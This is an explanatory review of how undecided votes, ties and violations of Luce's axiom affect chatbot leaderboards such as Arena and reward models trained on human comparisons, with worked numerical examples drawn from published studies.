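An ideal test of dropping "both bad" votes would remove the button and check whether the odds between two chatbots change. Arena added the button on 29 April 2023, but the public records begin only five days before that, so there are too few earlier votes for a comparison. The next best test uses a period when voters press the button increasingly often while the chatbots stay the same. Luce's axiom then predicts that the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes will not change, because only the strength of "both bad" has risen.

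Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a period. They selected 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both chatbots were fixed versions, either dated releases that the developer does not alter or models with published weights. They measured how the votes on each pair of chatbots changed over time, so the arrival of better chatbots could not affect the result.

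| Change per month, in percentage points | Whole period | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The most likely cause is that people's standards rose as they got used to better chatbots. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so new voters alone can't explain the trend. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests, and in periods when the site's design didn't change. They couldn't rule out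 every change in what people asked, because the records don't include the text of the requests.

#### Why the share could have moved

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a threshold model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*ₐ and *q*_b, and has a minimum standard *r*. If neither quality reaches *r*, the voter presses "both bad". Otherwise, a voter who picks a winner picks the one with the higher perceived quality.

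When *r* rises, the decisive votes that turn into "both bad" are those in which the better answer was only just acceptable. The stronger chatbot's share of the remaining votes stays the same only if it was winning those votes at its usual rate. The researchers point out that the threshold model doesn't guarantee this, and that whether it does happen depends on the noise in perceived quality. With independent Gumbel noise the share stays exactly the same, for the same reason that knowing which alarm clock rang first gives no information about when it rang.

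With normal noise, dropping the votes that reject both answers slightly exaggerates the stronger chatbot's share. Suppose that it would win 65% of forced choices, that the noise on each answer is independent with the same spread, and that there are no ties. It then gets 65.8% of the decisive votes when 10% of voters reject both answers, and 66.9% when 24% do.

#### What a flat trend rules out

"Both bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the 7.4 months of 2024 that the data cover. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger chatbot's share runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. Normal noise predicts a rise of about one point, so the data can't distinguish normal noise from Gumbel noise.

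The votes can rule out larger errors. Decisive votes fell from roughly 71% of the total to 56%, and the stronger chatbot's share of them averaged 66.5%. If the lost votes had come equally from the two chatbots, the stronger one's share would have risen by about four points. For its share to stay within the interval, between 59% and 74% of the lost votes must have come from the stronger chatbot. The half-win rule splits the lost votes evenly, so it is wrong for these votes. Dropping ties treats them as splitting about 66 to 34, which is within that range.

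However, this reasoning applies only to the people who started pressing "both bad" during 2024, not to those who had been pressing it all along, because a constant bias would produce no trend. Suppose the stronger chatbot would win 64% of forced choices, and 10% of its supporters and 20% of the weaker chatbot's supporters reject both answers. Its share of the decisive votes is then 66.7%. If standards rise until 19% and 28% reject both, its share is still 66.7%, because each chatbot's decisive votes have fallen by a tenth. The share shows no trend, even though the two groups reject both answers at different rates throughout, and dropping those votes always overstates the stronger chatbot's share by nearly three points.

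The flat trend is also an average across pairs of chatbots, so rises in some pairs could cancel falls in others, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge. In 2023, the stronger chatbot's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level before settling 4 to 6 points below it from December. This dip may mean little, because only 8% of the votes come from 2023 and they cover a small set of early chatbots. But the case for dropping rests on the 2024 votes, and it covers only "both bad" answers, since the rate of ties barely moved.

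The researchers recommend requiring every voter to pick one answer and separately asking whether each answer is acceptable. That would directly measure how often the supporters decline.

#### "Both bad" as a fixed standard

If "both bad" had a constant strength, it could be used to compare chatbots that were never paired, as the "don't know" option was in the earlier example with four options. Rising standards make such comparisons unsafe between chatbots from different periods. By August 2024, the average chatbot on the site would have been expected to score 78% against the average one from May 2023. With a constant standard, that improvement should have cut "both bad" votes from 19.4% to about 6%, but they ended at 20.6%.

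Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that unchanged pairs can correct for this. For each of 18 chatbots, they estimated the monthly rise in "both bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that rise from that chatbot's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An analyst who uses "both bad" as a standard therefore needs to keep some old chatbots in the comparison.

### Versions of the same chatbot

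Even if dropping ties is safe for each pair, the decisive votes may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.14 million decisive votes from the same records. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other chatbots implied only 60.3%.

To measure the pattern, the researchers multiplied the score gap by a number *k*:

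log-odds = *k* × (score of A − score of B).

The researchers estimated one *k* for each kind of relationship between chatbots. Unrelated chatbots have a *k* of 1. For versions of the same chatbot, *k* was 1.37, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. A *k* of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. In a nested logit, which puts related chatbots in the same nest, *k* is 1/θ, where θ is the nest parameter, so a *k* of 1.37 corresponds to a θ of 0.73. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave values above 1, but with less certainty.

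The estimate depends on what the analyst does with undecided votes.

| Treatment | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided votes dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half-win rule | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

"Sizes" are larger and smaller models of one generation, and "same company" means different generations from one developer.

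The tie rates explain the last row almost completely. When a pair is close to even, the half-win rule multiplies its log-odds by the share of votes that aren't ties. This is 56% for versions, which tie 44% of the time, and 65% for unrelated chatbots, which tie 35% of the time. Relative to the gaps between unrelated chatbots, the rule therefore multiplies the gaps between versions by 0.56/0.65, or 0.86, which lowers 1.37 to 1.18. The same calculation for sizes, which tie 43% of the time, gives 1.10. The half-win rule hides much of the effect because related chatbots tie more often.

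When only plain ties count as ties, Davidson's model gives a slightly higher figure for versions than dropping ties does. The figure falls to 1.21 only when "both bad" votes count as ties too. This is probably because the model shares its tie parameters between pairs, so it treats extra ties as evidence that two chatbots are close, but a vote that both answers are bad isn't evidence of that. The effect for versions is also based on only 17 pairs and is the least stable of the three.

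### What modelling ties improves

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether a better model predicts votes it was not fitted to. They gave each kind of relationship its own *k* and tendency to tie, which added six parameters. They scored the predictions by the average negative log-likelihood per vote, the kind of loss developers use in training, so lower is better.

With a random fifth of the votes held back, the six parameters reduced the loss per vote by 0.00096, from about 1.05. The tie parameters alone accounted for 0.00091 of that. The gain was about seven times as large for votes between related chatbots, and the tie parameters again accounted for nearly all of it. So knowing how two chatbots are related mainly helps to predict whether a voter will call a tie.

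The *k* values made the estimated odds of winning slightly more accurate. Plain scores put the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even, on the logarithmic scale, and adding *k* alone reduced this error to about 4%. But when the researchers estimated the correction on the older votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 votes, they couldn't tell whether it made the odds more accurate.

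The ranking hardly changed. Its correlation with the original was 0.9999, no chatbot's rating changed by more than 8 Elo points, and no two related chatbots swapped places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated chatbots, so the corrections have little influence on the overall order. Chen, Zheng and Zhu likewise found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings calculated without any undecided votes and ratings calculated with them as half-wins.

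Someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best can therefore drop ties with little worry. A developer deciding whether a new version beats the old one has more reason to be careful, because that decision depends on the odds between two closely related chatbots. Votes that compare the two versions directly avoid the problem with *k*. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 decisive votes of this kind measured the win rate to within three points, whereas votes comparing the versions with other chatbots left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

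However, a developer who drops ties must collect more direct votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates that a test needs 1,051 decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting that one chatbot wins 55% of the time rather than 50%. If 44% of votes are undecided, the developer must collect almost 1,900 in total.

### Ties that depend on the question and the pair

Tang and colleagues found that using draws made predictions worse, and Bakshi and colleagues found that modelling ties made them better. The two results are compatible because the studies used ties differently. In the ratings that Tang and colleagues tested, each draw pulls two scores together, as if it were evidence of equal strength. Bakshi and colleagues gave related chatbots a higher tendency to tie, so their model can predict a tie even when the scores aren't close. One study also measured whether the favoured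 outcome happened, while the other measured how much probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Ties can thus be predictable even when they are poor evidence that two chatbots are equal. Very easy requests produce ties because both answers are right, and two versions of one chatbot produce ties because they give nearly the same answer. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), by Ameli and colleagues, also found that a statistical model matches the rate of ties more easily when it lets that rate vary from pair to pair.

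Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, made both strengths and ties depend on the request. They trained a language model to read a request and estimate every chatbot's strength on it, along with a threshold for ties as in the Rao–Kupper model. In one version they also added an imaginary bad chatbot with a strength of 1. If A and B have strengths *a* and *b* on a request, then

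P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + *a* + *b*)

P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *tb* + 1),

where *t* is the tie threshold and ties take what the other three outcomes leave. With strengths of 3 and 2, "both bad" has a probability of 17%. On a harder request that cuts both strengths to a tenth, it rises to 67%. The imaginary chatbot works like the "don't know" option of constant strength described earlier, so the drift that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found would distort comparisons between years.

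If the rate of ties depends on the request, dropping ties gives more weight to requests on which people find it easy to choose. Suppose half of all requests are very easy to answer. On these, 48% of votes are ties, and the stronger chatbot would win 52% of forced choices. On the other half, 35% of votes are ties, and it would win 68%. Its overall share of forced choices would be 60%. Even if dropping ties gives the right share for each kind of request, the pooled share is 60.9%. The error is under one point, although the tie rates differ by as much as Tang and colleagues found. A larger error would require requests on which one chatbot does far better and voters declare far fewer ties.

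### A third answer on the menu

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges to test how a third answer affects the odds between two others. Eight chatbots answered 200 requests from Arena. Four judges (GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2) then picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 choices in all.

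Each test compared two menus. One had answers from a chatbot, its sibling and an outsider. The other replaced the sibling with an unrelated chatbot of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing the outsider over the first chatbot should be the same on both menus. If the sibling acts like a red bus, it takes votes mainly from the first chatbot, and those odds rise.

The odds rose for all four judges, by an average of 0.10 in log-odds (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). A rise of that size would move an even split between the outsider and the first chatbot to about 52.5–47.5.

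Some, and perhaps most, of the rise may come from pooling different requests. Suppose two siblings each have a strength of 3 on mathematics and 1 on poetry, while an outsider has 1 on mathematics and 3 on poetry. Half the requests are of each kind, and judges follow the axiom exactly on every request. If the third answer comes from an unrelated chatbot with a strength of 2 on both, the outsider and the first sibling each get a third of the votes. If it comes from the second sibling, the outsider gets 37% and the first sibling 31%. The second sibling takes more votes from the first sibling than from the outsider because both siblings are strong on mathematics.

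Bakshi and colleagues therefore also compared the odds within each request. The average rise shrank to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. It was still clearly positive for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each, but not for the other two judges. The siblings tended to succeed on the same requests, as the example assumes. So the red-bus effect is fairly clear for totals over many requests, but doubtful for a judge looking at one request.

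There is less evidence from people. In a dataset where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear red-bus effect. In all these tests the third option was another answer, so they don't show how a "tie" or "both bad" button affects the odds between the first two.

Bakshi and colleagues also looked for the *k* effect in summary comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020. Many of these pair two summaries by the same model, which is common in data for training reward models. Across 177,467 comparisons, *k* for such pairs was 1.17, which suggests that people choose more decisively between them than the scores imply. But *k* was only 1.02 in the training portion of the data and 1.08 in the rest, and neither figure was clearly different from 1. People also chose less decisively when two summaries were more alike in meaning, the opposite of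 the pattern on Arena. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

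## What goes wrong in AI training when the axiom fails?

A reward model trained on choices between two answers usually favours the type of answer that most people prefer, even when the judges violate Luce's axiom. This result can reverse when people choose from longer menus, when developers train a language model to match people's choice probabilities, or when the data contain near-copies of one answer. Dropping judges' undecided responses is also risky, because later training can make the model strongly favour one side of a difference that few people care about.

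### Longer menus

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) simulated a population in which 60% of people like one type of answer and 40% like another. The simulation leaves the types abstract, but suppose they are concise and detailed answers. There are 10 concise answers and 100 detailed ones. Each person finds all answers of their favourite type equally good and picks at random among those on the menu. The menus come from the starting language model, which produces a concise answer 80% of the time.

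When a menu has one concise answer and one detailed answer, 60% of people pick the concise one. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives a concise answer 1.5 times the strength of a detailed one, and a language model trained to maximize the score writes concise answers. When both answers on a menu are of the same type, people choose at random, so those choices don't affect this result.

Now suppose that every menu has two concise answers and one detailed answer. The 60% who like concise answers split between the two, like the bus riders in the red-bus problem, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A developer who fits the ratio rule to these shares finds that the detailed answer is a third stronger than either concise one, and training favours detailed answers even though most people prefer concise ones.

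Xu and colleagues prove when the reversal happens. Among menus that include both types, the concise answers get the lower score if their share of the picks is smaller than their share of the places. If the starting model writes a concise answer with probability *c* and each menu has *k* answers, their average share of the places is

(*c* − *c*^*k*) / (1 − *c*^*k* − (1 − *c*)^*k*).

With two answers this is always 1/2, so the type that most people like gets the higher score whatever *c* is. When *c* is 0.8, it is 60% for menus of three, the same as the share of people who like concise answers, so both types get the same score. For menus of four it is 66%, and detailed answers are scored as about 1.35 times as strong as concise ones. A starting model that already writes mostly what the majority wants therefore makes the problem worse.

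In the simulation, the language model ends up writing almost nothing but detailed answers, partly because the penalty for drifting from the starting model loses its influence as the data grow. If the penalty instead has a fixed weight β, the best attainable odds of writing one answer rather than another are

starting odds × e^(*g*/β),

where *g* is the gap between their scores. The starting odds here are 4 to 1 for concise answers. With menus of four, the model would still write concise answers 75% of the time if β were 1, but only about 17% of the time if β were 0.1.

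The researchers also produced the reversal in a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 with more background. They also used GPT-4 as the judge, instructing it to choose an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked an answer by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether it chose from two answers or four. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. One trained on 800 menus, each with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, predicted it in less than half of new pairs.

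The order reversed because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. With two answers from each model, the GPT-4 answers would have received 35% each and stayed ahead. The experiment shows that a real network can learn the wrong order, but it used lopsided menus and simulated judges, so we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

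Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice from a long menu into several pairwise comparisons might help. It doesn't help in the example with three answers if people name only their favourite, because the detailed answer then beats each concise one 40 times for every 30 times it loses. Full rankings restore the 60–40 split, because people who like concise answers rank both of them above the detailed one. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT avoid the problem in this way.

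### Matching choice probabilities

A language model that always gives the most popular answer ignores everyone who prefers another. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider five voters, three who prefer one answer and two who prefer another. They argue that a fairer model would give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%.

Inclusive learning aims at this by using the language model's own log-probabilities as the scores. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, training makes the model 1.5 times as likely to write A as B. Xu and colleagues show that this goes wrong even with two-answer menus. Each concise answer becomes 1.5 times as likely as each detailed one, but there are 100 detailed answers and only 10 concise ones, so the odds of writing a concise answer are 10 × 1.5 to 100, or 15 to 100.

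| Number of detailed answers | People who prefer concise | Concise answers written |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 1.5% |

The number of ways to phrase a detailed answer doesn't affect which answer people choose within a pair, but it determines what the model writes. Xu and colleagues prove that a related method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same flaw. They expect both methods to make models wordy, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. They did not test this theoretical prediction on a full language model.

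### Judges whose differences go unrecorded

The judges in these examples disagree, and the data don't record who belongs to which group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgments but isn't in the reward model's input. It can be the judge's identity or the instructions the judge received, as when a developer pools judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness.

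If all pairs are equally common in the data, a single reward provably ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count, and it can go against a majority. Suppose that 60 judges rank three answers ABC and 40 rank them BCA. A majority prefers A to B, but the reward ranks B first because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
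|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the judges think A is the best answer. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point with five voters and an added third option.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice to students, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from the other content and 20% gain 10 units from the grant information. The grant information has the higher average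 benefit, 2 units against 0.8, but the comparisons favour the other content by 80 to 20. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this loss of rare but important preferences among the failures that voting theory predicts.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no method can always recover a population's average scores from comparisons. Their proof uses pairs of populations like these two. In the first, everyone gives B twice the strength of A. In the second, half the judges give B 100 times the strength of A, and the rest give it about half the strength of A. A wins a third of the comparisons in both populations, but B's average lead in score is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second.

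Undecided answers can supply some of what is missing. If the high-income students had no preference about the grant information and said so, dropping their answers would leave only the low-income students, who all want it. The half-win rule would give it 60%. Dropping the undecided answers here keeps them from diluting the preferences of the students who care, whereas forcing a choice would add 80 random answers.

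Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tried this on Anthropic's data, which mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and could use the estimated ranges to find where the two goals conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favor harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

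### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's score depends on its average win rate, and therefore on which other answers are in the data. Procaccia and his co-authors therefore propose a condition they call robustness to approximate clones. If a developer adds an answer nearly identical to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and all other scores should barely change. The condition assumes enough comparisons for the win rates in the data to match those in the population.

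They prove that the standard method fails this test, even though it uses only pairwise comparisons. In their example, 40% of judges give A, B and C strengths of 100, 10 and 1, 30% give them 10, 1 and 100, and 30% give them 1, 100 and 10. Each answer's score in the table is the sum of its win rates against every answer in the data, counting one half for itself.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
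| After adding a copy of C | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

A has the highest score at first. B beats C 64% of the time, while A beats C only 45% of the time. Adding a copy of C makes C count twice, so B overtakes A, although A still beats B in 64% of direct comparisons. This happens because the judges differ. If they all shared one set of strengths, the Bradley–Terry model would fit and the copy would change nothing.

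The remedy is to give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. A program places each answer in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A near-copy mostly splits its neighbour's region with it, so the other weights change little. Procaccia and his co-authors prove that this method meets their condition.

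They illustrated it with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and then judged them in the role of three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the data to expose the flaw, and they note that ordinary answers to such a prompt may be more balanced. Nobody knows how often near-copies distort real training data.

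### When training respects majorities

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on human comparisons works so well despite these results. To save money, developers usually pay only one judge to label each pair, so an answer's win rate in a pair is either 0 or 1. An answer that beats every other in the data then has the highest possible average win rate. They prove that with one label per pair, the standard method always ranks such an answer first, and that if the labels are consistent with a single ranking of all the answers, the method reproduces it.

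However, the "majority" in this theorem is the single judge who labelled the pair. Suppose we pick a judge at random to label each pair in the example where 60 judges rank ABC and 40 rank BCA. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with probability 40%, and the labels form a circle in the remaining 24% of cases. So B is still slightly more likely than A to win. The theorem shows that the reward model follows its labels, but the labels can misrepresent the population.

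Xiao and colleagues also propose asking several judges about each pair and training only on the majority's choice. In the example, A then beats both B and C and gets the highest score. This method needs many more judgments, and it treats a 51–49 split like a 99–1 split, so the order of the scores means more than the gaps between them. Their loss also effectively drops exactly even splits by giving them no weight in either direction. They assume that each judge always prefers one option, and say that individual ties can be "resolved arbitrarily".

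No method can satisfy every majority if the majorities form a circle, as they do for three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. According to Xiao and colleagues, such circles become almost certain even with three judges as the number of answers grows. But a circle among mediocre answers may not matter if one answer beats them all. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the standard method can miss that answer when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. Nash learning would find it, because it trains a model to do well against any rival in head-to-head comparisons. Changing the weights in the ordinary loss may be enough. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a proof that suitable weights make this loss respect pairwise majorities.

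### What pairs cannot reveal

A developer needs to know which answers appeal to the same people in order to predict choices among three or more answers, or to adapt to individual users. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pooled pairwise choices can't reveal this. In Thurstone's model with correlated noise, for any set of correlations, infinitely many others predict exactly the same choices in every pair.

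In the simplest case, three options have the same average score and equally variable noise. Each pair splits evenly however the noise is correlated, but the split among all three depends on the correlations. A's noise might, for example, be unrelated to that of B and C.

| Correlation between B and C | Every pair | A is best of three | B is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% |
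| 0.5 | 50–50 | 38% | 31% |
| Almost 1 | 50–50 | 50% | 25% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from pairs and best-of-three choices together determine all the correlations, up to shifts and rescaling that never affect a choice. This is because they give the frequency of every ranking of three options. For instance, someone who prefers B to C but doesn't pick B from all three must rank A first, B second and C third. The share of people with that ranking is therefore B's share against C minus B's share of the three-way choices. The number of judgments needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is a serious obstacle when each answer in a dataset appears only once.

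Training on choices of the best of three helped a lot in simulations but only a little in real data. The researchers gave several models a person's ranking of four items and had them predict the person's choice between two others. In simulations where the items were equally good on average but strongly correlated, the model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while the ratio rule and a correlated model trained on pairs were right 50%. On a set of sushi rankings, the three-way model was right 68% of the time, the ratio rule 66% and the model trained on pairs 65%. On jokes and films, the three-way model did about as well as the ratio rule. In these datasets, general popularity mattered more than differences in taste.

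Correlations matter more when someone has to choose several options. For example, the best two-item sushi menu is tuna and fatty tuna under the ratio rule, but tuna and sea urchin under the three-way model. Tuna and fatty tuna appeal to the same people, so the second menu gives more people one of their favourites.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise data alone can't identify different types of judge, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. But a model in the same simulations that was given the identity of each rater was right 78% of the time. Developers who record who made each judgment, and collect enough from each judge, can therefore detect differences in taste without asking for choices among three or more options.

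A question that offers A, B and "don't know" also has three options, but the method of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues would still need forced choices between A and B to show whether "don't know" resembles A or B.

### Pairs that the reward model never sees

Dropping undecided answers can cause harm even if Luce's axiom holds exactly. Suppose people compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one ends with a friendly question. In 1,100 comparisons, they say "equal" 1,000 times, prefer the answer with the question 55 times, and prefer the one without it 45 times. Chance could easily produce the 55–45 split.

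If the developer drops the ties, the log-odds are 0.20. Under the half-win rule, the count becomes 555 to 545 and the log-odds are 0.018. Under the fixed-penalty formula, with β at 0.1 and even starting odds, a gap of 0.20 makes the language model 7.4 times as likely to end with the question as without it, while a gap of 0.018 makes it 1.2 times as likely. Dropping the ties therefore gives the model a strong habit based on a detail that ten people in eleven were indifferent about.

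If the axiom holds, the 0.20 is still the best estimate of what people would choose if they had to name a winner. The problem is that the developer's later training treats the odds of winning as a measure of how much better an answer is, when they measure how consistently people prefer it. The half-win rule also has a drawback, because it would shrink a real 55–45 preference just as much.

Pairs that people couldn't judge create a different risk. Suppose judges can check short calculations but answer "can't tell" about long proofs. If the developer drops those answers, the reward model learns only from short calculations, yet it has to score long proofs when it is used to train a language model. If correct short answers also tended to sound confident, the reward model may give higher scores to confident-sounding proofs that nobody has checked. Labeling the pairs of proofs half-half would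 not solve this, because it would teach the reward model that valid and flawed proofs deserve the same score.

Researchers have measured only parts of this process. Chen and colleagues, working on DPO, found large gaps between translations that an automatic metric scored as nearly equal, but did not test whether people noticed any resulting habits. Guo and colleagues trained on ties that people had chosen, but measured how often the model picked the winner in decisive pairs, which can't reveal arbitrary gaps in undecided ones. The formula implies that small gaps grow, but it describes ideal optimization, and real training usually stops earlier. The example of the unchecked proofs is entirely an inference.

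No published experiment seems to follow people's own undecided answers through the whole training process. A direct test would train two reward models on the same votes, one with the undecided answers and one without, and tune a language model against each. New judges could then check whether the language model tuned without the undecided answers had developed more habits that nobody asked for. Experts would have to judge the questions on which the original judges couldn't decide.

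### Training models to be indifferent

If arbitrary gaps are the problem, a developer could train a language model to be indifferent wherever people are. One version uses tasks in which only the overall pattern of answers can be right or wrong, such as naming a random number from 0 to 99 or putting a list of words in random order. Training would reward the model for spreading its answers evenly over many attempts. Another version trains the model to write two answers with equal probability whenever people judge them equal.

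The second version would make two answers equally likely even if the starting model was nine times as likely to write one as the other. The existing methods, the usual penalty and a 50-50 label in DPO, both keep the model near its original odds.

However, giving equally good texts equal probabilities would bring back the problem with inclusive learning. If people are indifferent between 10 concise answers and 100 detailed ones, the model would write detailed answers 91% of the time. To avoid this, the developer would have to equalize the probabilities of groups of similar answers, and decide where each group ends. And because indifference isn't transitive, a model that equalized each pair of neighbouring cups in Luce's coffee example would choose the first and last cups equally often, even though the drinker clearly prefers one of them.

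The proposal with random numbers avoids these difficulties, but it depends on the doubtful idea that learning to pick numbers evenly will carry over to other choices. A model could learn to pick numbers evenly and still favour friendly questions at the end of its answers. Both versions appear to be untested, and both require the developer to know that an answer of "equal" really means the options are equal.

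### The defence of the standard method

Defenders of the standard method can point out that it rarely uses Luce's axiom in the form that these examples challenge. Most developers show people two answers at a time, so an assumption about choices among three or more doesn't affect their data. They then look for the best answer, so the number of ways to phrase a worse one matters little. Xu and colleagues accept this and write that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common approach.

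This is a good reply to the examples with longer menus and probability matching. It is weaker against clones and hidden differences between judges. These distort scores even when all the data come from pairs, because each answer's single score has to summarize every comparison. Longer menus also occur in practice. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer service agent, whose choice becomes training data.

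The reply also assumes that the menu has only two options. If judges can answer "don't know", it has three. A developer who drops the "don't know" answers and treats the rest as forced choices is relying on the axiom, or on the weaker condition that judges who favor one answer say "don't know" at the same rate as judges who favor the other.
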